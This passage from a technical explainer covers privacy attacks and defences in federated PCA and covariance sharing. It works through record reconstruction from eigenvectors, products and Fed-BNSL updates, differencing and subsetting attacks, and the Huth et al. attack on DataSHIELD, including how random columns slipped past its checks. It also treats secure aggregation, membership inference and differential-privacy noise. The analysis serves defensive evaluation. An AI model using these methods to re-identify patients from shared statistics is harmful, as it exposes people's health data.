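If the client has a single record x and V is a single column v, the product is xxᵀv, which is the record multiplied by the number xᵀv. The server can also compute vᵀAv, which is that number squared. Dividing the message by the square root of vᵀAv gives the record, up to its sign. If the guess v is (1, 0, 0, …), the message is the first column of the matrix, and the calculation is the same as in the earlier one-record method.

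For more records, let Z = XV. Then the client's message is AV = XᵀZ, and the server can compute VᵀAV = ZᵀZ. Combining the two gives

AV(VᵀAV)⁺VᵀA = XᵀZ(ZᵀZ)⁺ZᵀX,

where ⁺ again denotes the pseudo-inverse and VᵀA is the transposed message. The matrix Z(ZᵀZ)⁺Zᵀ projects lists of n numbers, one per record, onto the space spanned by the columns of Z. If Z has n linearly independent columns, that space contains every such list, so the projection changes nothing and the right-hand side is XᵀX. A client with at most k records therefore reveals its whole matrix in one message for almost any guess.

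Take the client with the records (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0), and a guess whose two columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The client returns the first two columns of its matrix, (5, 4, 1) and (4, 5, 2). By symmetry the server also knows the start of the third column, (1, 2, ?). To find the missing entry, it takes the block with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), inverts it, and multiplies by (1, 2) on both sides:

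(1·5 − 2·1·2·4 + 4·5)/9 = (5 − 16 + 20)/9 = 1.

The last entry is 1, and the server has the full matrix.

When a client has more than k records, the server can get the missing equations from several rounds. Suppose hospitals A and B from the four-patient example run the iteration with k = 1. The server's first guess is (1, 0), and A returns (5, 4). If we ignore the rescaling, the next guess is the sum of the two hospitals' products, (10, 8), and A returns (82, 80). The server subtracts ten times A's first message from the second to get (32, 40), then divides by 8 to get (4, 5), the second column of A's matrix.

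The server can join all its guesses side by side into one wide V. For the clinic with 20 patients and 20,000 gene measurements, two rounds with k = 10 provide enough columns in principle. One of the 500-patient hospitals would need 100 independent guesses with k = 1, because its matrix normally has 100 nonzero eigenvalues. If the iteration stops after ten rounds, the server has only 955 independent equations for the matrix's 5,050 distinct entries.

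Rounding errors make this attack harder in practice. The guesses approach the true components, so later ones are nearly parallel and their products add little that the server can distinguish from rounding. The 1,000 rounds that Hartebrodt and Röttger ran on digit images therefore revealed less than their number suggests. A server that broke the protocol could avoid this by choosing perpendicular guesses. If it sent (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, each product would be one column of the matrix.

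### Updates that can be solved backwards

Clients in other kinds of federated learning also send results computed from their covariance matrices. Fed-BNSL, a method from 2022, learns a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of the measurements that directly influence one another. In each round, a client with covariance matrix Σ (its local matrix divided by its number of records) returns

B = (Σ + ρI)⁻¹(ρW − β + Σ).

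Here W is the current shared network, β is a matrix of correction terms, ρ is a fixed positive number and I is the identity matrix. The server knows all of these, so Σ is the only unknown. *Differentially Private and Federated Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks* shows how to solve for it. Multiplying both sides by Σ + ρI and collecting the terms with Σ gives Σ(B − I) = ρ(W − B) − β, and therefore

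Σ = (ρ(W − B) − β)(B − I)⁻¹.

The printed version has the inverse on the left, which can matter in later rounds but not in the first. In the first round, W and β are zero and B − I equals −ρ(Σ + ρI)⁻¹, which is always invertible, so the attack always works. The paper reports that an inverse generally exists in later rounds too.

Hospital A's covariance matrix Σ has rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5). With ρ = 0.5, its first message, B, has rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), which could be mistaken for a rough estimate of a network. The server recovers Σ exactly by computing ρB(I − B)⁻¹.

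The paper's alternative adds a penalty that sets most entries of B to zero, so clients send only a few numbers and the closed formula no longer applies. The server receives less, but what it still receives isn't guaranteed to be harmless, so the paper's private version also adds noise. In a new method, a d×d message is a warning sign if it is computed by a fixed formula from the covariance matrix and numbers the server knows.

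### Subtracting one version from another

The attacks on eigenvectors and products work best against small clients, but differencing (subtracting one version of a matrix from another) works against clients of any size. If one of a hospital's 500 patients withdraws between two releases of the uncentred matrix, the contributions of the other 499 cancel exactly, leaving only the contribution of the patient who withdrew.

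Centring does not change much. If the other n patients have average m, the centred matrix with the patient included exceeds the one without by

n/(n + 1) · (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ.

The server recovers x − m. If it also has the average m, it can add m to get x. When several patients join or leave together, the difference is that group's matrix, so three new patients are as exposed as a client with three records.

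The same subtraction works on smaller messages. If two runs of subspace iteration start from the same guess v, a client's first messages differ by xxᵀv, a multiple of the missing patient's record. The difference reveals the record for nearly any v, even with k = 1.

An attacker who can choose subgroups doesn't have to wait for anyone to leave. DataSHIELD, an open-source system for analysing health data without moving the data, lets approved researchers send commands to hospitals' computers and receive summary statistics. A researcher might request the covariances of all 500 patients, then those of the 499 patients left after excluding the only one aged 97. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *DataSHIELD*, call this a subsetting or difference attack. By default, the system refuses to create subsets with fewer than three rows, but a subset of 499 passes that check. Avraam and colleagues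 also recommend analysing a fixed snapshot instead of a live database. This prevents differences caused by patients joining or leaving, but not differences between subsets the researcher chooses.

### An attacker who supplies the known columns

Someone who knows enough of a client's columns can solve for a secret one. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, noticed that an attacker may not need to know any existing column, because many systems let an analyst add new ones. Their attacker is the researcher who runs the analysis and needs three functions:

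- one that returns the average of a column;
- one that returns the covariance of two columns;
- one that places n known, linearly independent columns on the data holder's computer, each with one value per patient.

Let x be a secret column, such as the patients' body-mass index (BMI), and let y₁ to yₙ be the known columns. Rearranging the formula for the covariance gives, for each i,

yᵢᵀx = (n − 1)·Cov(x, yᵢ) + n·mean(x)·mean(yᵢ).

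The attacker knows everything on the right, so these are n linear equations for the n values in x. If Y is the matrix with columns y₁ to yₙ and c lists the right-hand sides, then x = (Yᵀ)⁻¹c.

For example, suppose three patients have BMIs of 22, 31 and 25, with an average of 26. The attacker adds the column (1, 0, 0) and learns that its covariance with BMI is −2. The equation gives 2·(−2) + 3·26·(1/3) = 22, the first patient's BMI.

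DataSHIELD would reject this request. Its covariance function required more than six records, and each value in a column with only two distinct values had to appear at least three times. Huth and colleagues avoided the second rule by filling their columns with random draws from a normal distribution. Such draws almost never repeat, and the resulting columns are almost certain to be linearly independent.

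A test of the attack in DataSHIELD 6.2.0 used synthetic health data from the software's tutorial. The attacked computer held 250 complete records. The recovered BMI values differed from the true ones by at most 2×10⁻¹², essentially the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The attack time grew in proportion to the number of patients because almost all of it was spent sending requests. Solving the equations took 0.004 seconds for the largest sample. The attacker could repeat the procedure for every other variable and hospital.

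Another DataSHIELD rule limits the number of variables in a covariance request, but it does not prevent this attack because it applies to each request separately. Since *Version 6.0.0*, the covariance function has limited the number of variables to a set share of the number of records, by default 33 variables per 100 records. The rule is useful for PCA because it stops a clinic with 20 patients from releasing a matrix for more than six variables at once. According to *dsBase*, the manual for DataSHIELD's basic functions (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the covariance function returns sums, sums of products and counts, the same message that a client sends in one-round federated PCA. Huth and colleagues needed 250 known columns and the secret one, far more than the 82 variables that 250 records allow, but they asked about only two columns at a time.

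Huth and colleagues also recovered the data to numerical accuracy outside DataSHIELD, in TensorFlow Federated 0.36.0, Google's framework for experiments with federated learning. On platforms that run models written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, an analyst may not be able to place columns on the data holder's computer directly. The analyst can instead write a known column y into the code of a regression with one predictor. The regression returns the slope Cov(x, y)/Var(y), and the analyst, who knows Var(y), can multiply by it to get Cov(x, y). On these platforms, a reviewer is expected to check custom code before it runs on real data, but a simple regression might look harmless.

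### Why fresh noise is not enough

Adding random noise to every average and covariance before returning it prevents exact recovery in a single run, because the noise passes through (Yᵀ)⁻¹ and causes errors in the recovered values. But if the noise has an average of zero and is drawn afresh for every answer, the attacker can repeat the procedure R times and average the results. This divides the variance of the errors by R, so 100 runs reduce the typical error tenfold. Huth and colleagues proved that the average converges to the true data, and simulated up to 1,000 runs at four noise levels.

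Giving the same noisy answer to repeated questions would not stop this attack, because new random columns make every question different. It would help with the ordinary messages of federated PCA. If a hospital sends the same local matrix every month with fresh noise, the server can average the copies, and after 100 months the typical error in each entry falls to a tenth of its original size. If the hospital adds noise once and resends that noisy matrix, the later copies reveal nothing more. But when the records change, the hospital has to release a new noisy matrix, which increases the privacy loss.

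### What a privacy budget changed

Differential privacy limits repeated queries with a fixed total ε, called the privacy budget. Each noisy answer uses part of the budget, and the system stops answering when none is left. Huth and colleagues estimated how much ε their attack would use by adding up the ε for its n covariances and one average. They tried budgets from ln 1.01, at which one patient's data can change the probability of any output by at most 1%, to ln 3 (about 1.1), at which it can change that probability by up to a factor of three.

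The attack failed within these budgets because the attacker could not complete enough runs to average out the errors at any noise level Huth and colleagues tested. For a given budget, noisier answers generally made the attacker more accurate, which they attribute to the extra runs that noisier answers allow. By simple accounting, noisier answers should make the attacker less accurate. With ten times the noise, each answer uses about a tenth as much of the budget, which allows ten times as many runs, but averaging away the added noise takes a hundred times as many. The result may therefore depend on details of their set-up.

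The budget also stopped honest researchers. Computing a single covariance used up the whole budget even with a lot of noise, and researchers could not compute the averages, variances and covariance of two variables, an ordinary analysis, at any noise level tested. Huth and colleagues concluded that differential privacy prevents the attack but is impractical for standard tools such as linear models.

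This is a fair warning for small studies with strict privacy budgets, but not for large ones. The attacked computer had only 250 complete records, and even the whole tutorial dataset has 9,379, spread over three computers. One patient's largest possible effect on an average or covariance is inversely proportional to the number of patients, so adding the same noise to a covariance computed from 10,000 records instead of 250 gives an ε about a fortieth as large. A maximum ε of ln 3 is also strict, and many practical uses of differential privacy allow more.

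Larger samples also increase the number of covariances the attacker needs, which is one per patient, without changing how many the researcher needs. A researcher with five variables needs 15 variances and covariances however many patients there are. The researcher can reduce the privacy loss further by requesting a single noisy copy of the whole matrix instead of each number separately. That copy provides every variance and covariance, and the principal components can be computed from it with no additional privacy loss.

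### What DataSHIELD has changed

Huth and colleagues preferred to keep attackers from using the third function by having the software process a supplied column immediately instead of storing it where other functions can use it. They reported the attack to DataSHIELD's developers three weeks before publishing the first version of their paper in 2022. Avraam, Burton and colleagues replied on the project's behalf in *Statement* (2022) that the attack did not materially change data protection in studies with strong rules on access. They said that researchers sign agreements not to identify anyone, that the system logs every command, and that a many-step attack leaves a pattern a program could look for. They also promised to update the functions involved.

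The main technical change is a setting that blocks groups of functions. According to *Disclosure control*, DataSHIELD introduced it in version 6.2, the version that Huth and colleagues attacked, but the default still permitted everything. Avraam and colleagues (2025) report that version 6.3 changed the default to "banana", which blocks the function that Huth and colleagues had used to upload their columns, along with functions that generate sequences and random numbers.

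| Setting in version 6.3 | Known ways to supply columns | Known ways to form revealing subsets |
|---|---|---|
| permissive | allowed | allowed |
| banana (default) | blocked | allowed |
| avocado | allowed | blocked |
| non-permissive | blocked | blocked |

The default therefore stops the published attack but still allows differencing by a researcher who can form subsets. A hospital that wants protection from both must choose the strictest setting, which also blocks routine operations such as combining columns into a table and recoding values. Even the default blocks some harmless work. On the DataSHIELD forum, a user named Bodil, who was testing the software on a local server, reported that it refused to generate random numbers.

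Blocking functions one by one also depends on finding every function an attacker could use. Wheater (2025), in *dsBase and dsBaseClient 6.3.4*, announced another setting, "carrot", to fix a disclosure problem in the existing settings. It blocks everything "banana" blocks, plus the functions for repeating values and stacking rows, which an attacker could presumably use to build known columns in another way.

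DataSHIELD still relies mainly on controlling who uses it. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* acknowledges that a malicious authorised researcher may be able to recover some individual data, but its authors know of no real attack of this kind. Avraam and colleagues list automatic monitoring of commands as work in progress and differential privacy as a possible addition. Huth and colleagues object that if security depends on trusting the analyst, the hospitals could simply give the analyst the data.

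Logs and the threat of losing access can deter a researcher who would have to send hundreds of strange requests. They would do much less to deter a curious server in federated PCA, because it can recover a matrix from eigenvectors or products that the clients were supposed to send, and the calculation leaves no trace in the clients' logs.

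## Secure aggregation and what the total matrix still reveals

Under secure aggregation, the server can no longer single out the clinic with three patients, because the clients mask their messages with random numbers that cancel when the server adds the messages together.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 5, 3 and 9 for one entry of their local matrices, and the server should learn only the sum, 17. They agree to calculate modulo 100, which means adding or subtracting 100 until a result lies between 0 and 99. Each pair also agrees on a secret random number in that range, called a mask: 62 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 88 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

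- A sends 5 + 62 + 17 = 84.
- B sends 3 − 62 + 88 = 29.
- C sends 9 − 17 − 88 = −96, which becomes 4.

The server adds 84, 29 and 4 to get 117, which is 17 modulo 100. The messages reveal nothing beyond this sum. If the values had been 10, 7 and 0, masks of 50, 24 and 72 would have produced the same three messages, and suitable masks exist for any other values that add up to 17.

Each entry of the matrix needs its own mask, and exchanging that many random numbers would require a lot of communication. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) solved this for mobile phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of clients derives one short secret from public messages (Diffie–Hellman key agreement), then uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into one mask per matrix entry.

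### Rounding to a finite range

The masks work on whole numbers, so each client first multiplies its entries by a fixed factor and rounds them. In the 20-hospital example, no entry of the total matrix can exceed 10,000 in absolute value, because there are 10,000 records of length at most 1. With a factor of 65,536, the scaled entries of the total lie within about ±655 million. A modulus of 2³², about 4.3 billion, is large enough for this range, and the server reads results in the upper half of the modulus range as negative numbers. If the modulus were too small, large sums would wrap around to wrong values without warning.

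Rounding changes each hospital's entry by at most 0.0000076 after scaling back, and the errors from all 20 hospitals add up to at most 0.00015. With an eigengap of 1,000, errors of this size rotate the first component by less than 0.002 degrees.

### Clients that drop out

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 84 + 29 = 113, which is 13 modulo 100, although A and B's values add up to 8. The extra 5 comes from the masks that A and B share with C, since 17 + 88 = 105. A and B could tell the server these masks, but they might lose their connections too. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, each client therefore splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every other client before anyone sends data. Any t shares can rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

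This creates a new danger if C was merely slow, because its message, 4, may arrive after the server has rebuilt the masks. The server can then add 105 and recover C's value, 9. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that C had dropped out. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask that only it knows, and distributes shares of that mask as well. The other clients give the server their shares of a client's key if it drops out, or their shares of its second mask if it doesn't. An honest client never gives the server both kinds of share for the same client.

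Hospitals may not need such a complex protocol. *FederBoost* (2020), a method for training decision trees, uses a much simpler one because it assumes the participants are large organisations that stay to the end. If a hospital does drop out, the consortium can restart the round with fresh masks.

In sPLINK, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues use a separate party, the compensator, instead of pairwise masks. Each client adds random noise to its message and sends the noise to the compensator, which adds up the noise from all clients and sends only the sum to the server. The server then subtracts this sum from the total of the noisy messages. This is easy to run, but a server and compensator that work together can recover every client's message.

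### When the other clients collude

If A and B work with the server, they can subtract their own values from the sum to get C's: 17 − 5 − 3 = 9. No protocol can prevent this, because C's value follows from the sum and the other two values. In the 20-hospital study, 19 colluding hospitals could recover the last hospital's local matrix and use it as if that hospital had sent it openly. In a study with two hospitals, each can work out the other's matrix by subtracting its own from the total.

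With fewer colluders, the attackers learn the sum of the remaining clients' matrices. Bonawitz and colleagues show how to keep many clients in that sum, even if the server breaks the protocol. For 20 clients, they would set the threshold t to 14, so that the sum includes at least eight honest clients even if up to six others collude. Eight hospitals with 500 patients each would contribute 4,000 records to the sum, but eight clinics with 20 patients each would contribute only 160.

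A dishonest server could also invent clients to outnumber the real ones, so this version of the protocol needs a trusted directory of the clients' public keys. The protocol doesn't check the values that clients send, so one faulty matrix can spoil the total, and the masks make it hard to find out which client sent it.

Secure aggregation also does not prevent differencing. If the server obtains the total matrix once with client C and once without, and the other clients' records have not changed, it can subtract one total from the other to get C's local matrix.

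### What the masks cost

Each of the 20 hospitals would transmit and receive about 25 kilobytes under Bonawitz and colleagues' formula for communication, including 20 kilobytes for the masked matrix. In their test over a wide-area network, 500 clients each contributed 100,000 numbers, enough for a matrix of 446 measurements. The run took about 15 seconds and used just under a megabyte of data per client. In a separate simulation of the same size, the server's computing time rose from 2 seconds to 143 seconds when 30% of the clients dropped out.

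Later protocols scale better. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* introduced SecAgg+, in which each client's work grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of clients. LightSecAgg, described in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025), lets the server reconstruct the sum of the masks in one step, however many clients drop out. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) derives the minimum communication and randomness such protocols need.

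None of these protocols reduces the size of the matrix. With 20,000 genes and 32 bits per entry, each client must still send about 800 megabytes.

The loss of accuracy is negligible. Nasirigerdeh and colleagues split the genetic data of 3,699 people among four simulated sites and found the same significant variants with sPLINK as with a pooled analysis. They attribute the largest discrepancy, between p-values of 4.4×10⁻¹⁶ and 3.1×10⁻¹⁶, to floating-point precision.

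### Hiding the total as well

Secure aggregation still shows the server the total matrix or, in subspace iteration, the total of the products in every round. SF-PCA, a system by Froelicher and colleagues, hides these totals too, using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each data provider holds part of the decryption key, and decryption requires all of them to take part.

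SF-PCA runs a form of subspace iteration on encrypted guesses. Each provider multiplies the encrypted guess by its own records, which need no encryption because they never leave its computer, and the providers add up the encrypted products. This step is comparatively fast because multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one is about eight times faster than multiplying two encrypted ones. Making the columns perpendicular and of length 1 is harder. It requires division and square roots, which SF-PCA approximates with polynomials because the encryption supports only addition and multiplication.

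The approximation can reduce accuracy somewhat. On five of six datasets, including the lung cancer records, SF-PCA's components had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a standard PCA. On the sixth, images of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.99 for the same algorithm without encryption. SF-PCA still did much better than merging locally computed components, which gave 0.75 on the digits and 0.70 on the lung cancer data.

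SF-PCA took 2.2 hours to find five components of the 60,000 digit images with six providers. An alternative in which the providers split their data among computing servers would have taken an estimated 22.7 hours. Doubling the number of providers increased SF-PCA's running time by only about 10%. But each provider had to send 3.8 gigabytes for any dataset with up to 8,192 measurements, roughly 150,000 times as much as a hospital must send to mask a 100×100 matrix.

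For most consortia, the choice between masking and SF-PCA depends on whether the total matrix is safe to show to the server. Neither method protects the finished result. For this reason, *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of cryptography combined with differential privacy, excludes systems that rely only on cryptography.

### The study as one large client

The total matrix is the local matrix that a single client holding everyone's records would compute, so the attacks on local matrices still work, but with the size of the whole study in place of the size of one client. For example, secure aggregation adds together the columns of two patients with the same rare diagnosis at different hospitals, but if only one patient in the entire study has the diagnosis, the uncentred total still contains a column that is that patient's record.

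The test based on zero eigenvalues also works on the total matrix whenever the study has fewer records than measurements, as gene studies often do. Daniele Malpetti and colleagues measured how well the test works in *FPLIER* (May 2026). Their method describes gene activity by a small number of patterns linked to known groups of genes. It first adds up the clients' local matrices with SecAgg+, and the server sees the total.

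Their attacker is a server that has someone's gene profile. It projects the profile onto the space spanned by the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. If only a small part of the profile lies outside that space, this suggests that the person is a member of the dataset. They measured the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random outsider, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

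One simulated consortium had three sites with 618, 323 and 91 kidney cancer samples. The other, based on the earlier MultiPLIER study, had four sites with 83 to 430 samples from studies of leukaemia and sepsis. Each site trained on 90% of its samples and kept the rest out of training to serve as outsiders in the test. Malpetti and colleagues then added increasing amounts of public gene data and repeated the kidney experiment with only the 2,000 most variable genes.

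| Consortium | Genes | Records without public data | Records with all public data | Attack on the total matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 18,113 | 927 | 10,211 | highly effective throughout |
| Kidney, fewer genes | 2,000 | 927 | 10,211 | near-perfect up to 1,857 records, near chance from 2,322 |
| MultiPLIER | 6,574 | 937 | 33,327 | near-perfect up to 5,796 records, near chance from 7,416 |

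The attack was almost perfect when there were fewer records than genes, but it collapsed as soon as there were more. At that point the matrix normally has full rank, meaning no eigenvalue is zero. Malpetti and colleagues conclude that a consortium should aim for well over one record per gene, by adding public data or dropping genes. They acknowledge that this protection is empirical and has no formal guarantee.

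### Why full rank is not enough

The first half of this result is solid, and a study with fewer records than genes should not show its total matrix to anyone it doesn't trust. The second half is much weaker, because the attack fails at full rank whatever the matrix contains. The eigenvectors then span the whole space, so every profile equals its own projection and the remainder is zero for members and outsiders alike. This attack would fail even if the attacker knew all the records but one and could find the last by subtraction.

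A better test for this case uses the score

xᵀS⁻¹x,

where S is the total matrix and x is the candidate's centred record. The score is large if x lies far out in a direction in which the other records vary little. It is the full-rank version of the stricter membership test for a single client's matrix.

The four patients from the first example have two measurements each, and their matrix, with rows (10, 8) and (8, 10), has full rank, so the projection test cannot distinguish members from outsiders. But the scores can still rule out some outsiders. The four members, (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), each have a score of 0.5, while an outsider with the record (2, −1) has a score of 2.28. No member can score above 1, so this record cannot be in the data.

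The limit exists because every member has contributed to S. If a person scores q against the matrix of everyone else, adding that person's xxᵀ lowers the score to q/(1 + q). The first patient scores 1 against the other three and 0.5 once included (keeping the average fixed).

The average score of n members with d measurements each is always d/n, because their scores add up to the trace of S⁻¹S, which is d. For outsiders the average depends on the data. If all records come from the same normal distribution, centred on a known average, it is

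d/(n − d − 1).

With twice as many records as measurements, members average 0.5 and outsiders about 1.0. The gap narrows as the study grows, but the individual scores also vary less when there are more measurements. This table shows the averages and the approximate AUC for normally distributed records:

| Measurements | Records | Average of members | Average of outsiders | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
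| 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 2,322 | 0.86 | 6.23 | above 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 10,211 | 0.196 | 0.244 | above 0.99 |

The last two rows have the dimensions of the smaller kidney experiment, one just after the projection test failed and the other with all the public data included. Under ideal conditions, this test would be almost perfect in both. The third row represents the 20-hospital study, where it would do little better than guessing.

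In large studies, the AUC depends on how the number of records n compares with d√d, not with the number of measurements d, so one record per measurement is the wrong threshold. The value of d√d is 1,000 for 100 measurements but about 89,000 for 2,000. A consortium measuring 2,000 genes would need about 900,000 records to lower the AUC to 0.52.

These results would be less clear-cut on real data because gene profiles don't follow one normal distribution. A typical outsider may score lower than a member with a rare type of tumour, and an outsider with a close relative or a repeat sample in the data may look like a member. Genes that rise and fall together also produce very small eigenvalues, and S⁻¹ magnifies any measurement error in those directions, so a member's profile measured in another laboratory might score like an outsider's. An attacker could partly compensate by comparing people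 with the same disease or by ignoring the smallest eigenvalues.

Public data may also offer less protection than its quantity suggests, because a server that knows which public records went into the total can subtract them. In the smaller kidney experiment, that would leave 927 private records for 2,000 genes, and the projection test would work again. To prevent this, Malpetti and colleagues had each site secretly leave out a random tenth of its samples, public ones included. But the server could try to use the score to identify which public records the sites had kept, and it has exact copies of those records, so measurement error would not interfere. Even with a few hundred mistakes, the remaining matrix would be well short of full rank.

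### Published components

An attacker may not need the total matrix. *Membership Inference Attack Against Principal Component Analysis* (Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker intercepts only the top k principal components. The attacker projects a candidate's record onto them and guesses that the person is a member if the remainder, the part of the record that the projection doesn't capture, is short. Members tend to have shorter remainders because the components fit the records they came from slightly better than other records.

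They tried this on two tables, with 13 and 14 attributes, and on 450-pixel photographs of faces and 784-pixel images of digits. With 1,000 images, the AUC reached 0.9 for faces and digits, and with 1,680 faces it still exceeded 0.8. The tables were much safer, with an AUC of a little over 0.6 for one and about 0.55 for the other, even with only 100 records.

The attack on the face photographs is the best evidence that full rank does not protect real data. The dataset had 3.7 photographs per pixel, well above the threshold in *FPLIER*, yet the attack worked because it left out some of the components. Malpetti and colleagues' attacker always used every component with a nonzero eigenvalue, which made the remainders vanish.

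Malpetti and colleagues also attacked their finished model, which anyone could download after release. The attack's AUC was lower than against the total matrix and declined more gradually as they added public data. For two of the four MultiPLIER sites it hardly declined, even with five records per gene, and a different random split gave the same pattern. They suggest that each site run the attack on the model using its own training and held-out samples, and block the release if the attack works too well.

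SF-PCA can keep the components encrypted and give each hospital only its own patients' positions along them. This helps against outsiders, but a hospital with more patients than measurements per patient can usually work out the components by comparing its patients' records with their positions.

### What noise did to the attack

Zari and colleagues also added differential privacy noise to the covariance matrix before computing the components. With the Gaussian mechanism and ε between 0.01 and 1, the attack's AUC was barely above 0.5 on the three datasets for which they report it. The noisy components were still good for the two tabular datasets but poor for the face and digit images, which have far more measurements per record.

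Laplace noise stopped the attack at much larger values of ε than Gaussian noise did. On the faces, Laplace noise with ε = 10,000 protected about as well as Gaussian noise with ε = 1. An ε of 10,000 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the failure of this one attack is poor evidence that the components are private, and mainly shows that the attack is sensitive to noise. The Gaussian results are more reassuring because they come with a meaningful guarantee. However, Zari and colleagues set δ to 1/N for N records, while Capano and colleagues describe values far below 1/N as typical.

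### Positions of individual people

Patients' positions along the components, often called PCA embeddings, pose a different risk. Each embedding describes one patient, so secure aggregation cannot hide it in a sum without making it useless for describing that patient.

Anyone who has the components and the average can turn an embedding back into an approximate record. In the four-patient example, the first patient's position of 2.12 along (1, 1) gives (6.5, 4.5), compared with true results of (7, 4). The approximation gets closer as the analyst keeps more components. A neural network trained on data from similar people can improve it further by learning which details usually accompany a given position. *Harmony-based data integration for distributed single-cell multi-omics data* (Yuan, Rong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which such networks recovered significant parts of the original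 data from embeddings.

Yuan and colleagues' own method combines single-cell measurements from several institutions without sharing individual cells' embeddings. The institutions group similar cells into clusters and exchange only summaries, such as each cluster's average embedding and the number of its cells at each institution. Yuan and colleagues rate the risk of these summaries as minimal. That is reasonable for large clusters, but if an institution has only one cell in a cluster, the average it sends is that cell's embedding.

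## Choosing what differential privacy protects and limiting each contribution

Adding noise to the total matrix protects people against everyone who later sees the result. Before adding it, the analyst must decide whom or what the privacy guarantee covers and ensure that no contribution can exceed a known limit.

### One record, one person or one hospital

If the protected unit is one record x, adding or removing it changes the total matrix by xxᵀ. The Frobenius norm of xxᵀ is the squared length of x, because the squares of the matrix's entries sum to (x₁² + … + x_d²)². If no record is longer than C, the sensitivity is therefore at most C².

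Many patients have several records, such as one per visit. A person with m records can change the matrix by up to mC², which happens when all the records have length C and point the same way. To protect people with up to ten visits, the analyst can add ten times as much noise. Alternatively, the hospital can add up each person's m matrices and, if the sum's Frobenius norm exceeds a bound B, scale the sum down to norm B. With B = C², the noise is the same as for single records, but someone with ten visits can influence the components no more than someone with one record of length C.

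More visits per patient cannot make up for having too few patients. The estimator in *Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy* (2024) needs at least about d/ε people to estimate the averages of d measurements, no matter how many samples each person provides.

In federated data, a patient may have records at two hospitals. Each hospital can limit only the records it holds, so a patient limited to B at each hospital may contribute 2B in total. The consortium must either match patients across hospitals or assume a maximum number of hospitals per patient.

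The protected unit can also be a whole client. In the 20-hospital example, protecting all 500 of a hospital's records together raises the sensitivity from 1 to 500. This requires 500 times the noise, which would make the components useless at any ordinary ε. Protecting whole clients makes more sense for a study with thousands of phones, each belonging to one person.

Authors do not always name the unit of privacy accurately. Hanada and colleagues promise "site-level" privacy in their abstract, but their definition compares datasets that differ in one patient's record. Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that assumptions such as the choice of unit deserve more scrutiny than the exact value of ε.

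### Removing a patient or replacing one

Some papers compare datasets in which one record has been replaced instead of added or removed. Replacing x with y changes the total matrix by xxᵀ − yyᵀ, and

‖xxᵀ − yyᵀ‖² = |x|⁴ + |y|⁴ − 2(xᵀy)² ≤ 2C⁴.

The sensitivity is therefore at most √2·C², which it reaches when x and y are perpendicular and both have length C. With the same noise and δ = 10⁻⁵, a guarantee of ε = 1 for adding or removing a record becomes about ε = 1.5 for replacing one. When two papers differ in this choice, their values of ε are comparable only after this conversion.

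For records of p yes/no features, Hanada and colleagues use a looser bound of 2p, the sum of the largest possible norms of xxᵀ and yyᵀ. Every entry of both matrices is 0 or 1, so each of the p² entries of their difference is at most 1 in absolute value, and the norm of the difference is at most p. Using p instead of 2p would have halved the noise in XᵀX without weakening the guarantee.

The number of records, n, is secret under the add/remove definition, because adding or removing a patient changes it. Under the replacement definition, n stays the same and can be published without any privacy loss. Koskela and colleagues use the add/remove definition but treat n as public, which is a common compromise. Computing the principal components does not require n, because dividing a matrix by n does not change its eigenvectors.

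*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) weakens the guarantee to reduce the noise. It considers only replacements within a distance r of the original record, which limits the change in the matrix to 2Cr. With C = 1 and r = 0.1, the sensitivity falls from 1.41 to 0.2. An attacker may then learn a patient's approximate values, but has difficulty working out the exact ones. This may be enough if the concern is reconstruction, but not if the approximate values are themselves sensitive.

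### Clipping

Most medical measurements have no firm upper limit, so someone has to enforce the bound C. Clipping does this by replacing any record x longer than C with x·C/|x|, which has length C and the same direction. Each hospital can clip its own records, but should do so after centring and scaling, because those steps change the records' lengths.

A clipping bound C that is too small can change the principal components. Suppose eight of ten patients have centred records (1, 0) or (−1, 0), four of each, and the other two have (0, 3) and (0, −3). The squared values sum to 8 along the first axis and 18 along the second, so the first principal component points along the second axis. Clipping records to length C = 1 reduces the second sum to 2, so the component points along the first axis instead, as it does for any C below 2.

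If the two long records are measurement errors, clipping has improved the analysis. Kim and Jung (2025), in *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis*, clip partly for this reason. They also rely on the result that, for any elliptical distribution, rescaling centred records without changing their directions preserves the components and their order. Elliptical distributions include the normal distribution and others with more extreme values. The result does not cover the example because its long records point in a direction that no short record shares, as might happen with a rare disease.

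A bound that is too large reduces accuracy, because the noise grows with C². In the four-patient example, every centred record has length √5 and the eigengap is 16. With C = √5, the sensitivity is 5, so the eigengap is 3.2 times the sensitivity. With C = 1, the sensitivity falls to 1 and the eigengap to 3.2, which leaves the ratio unchanged. With C = 10, clipping doesn't alter the records, so the eigengap stays at 16 while the sensitivity rises to 100. When records have similar lengths, choosing a bound that is too low is therefore safer than choosing one that is too high.

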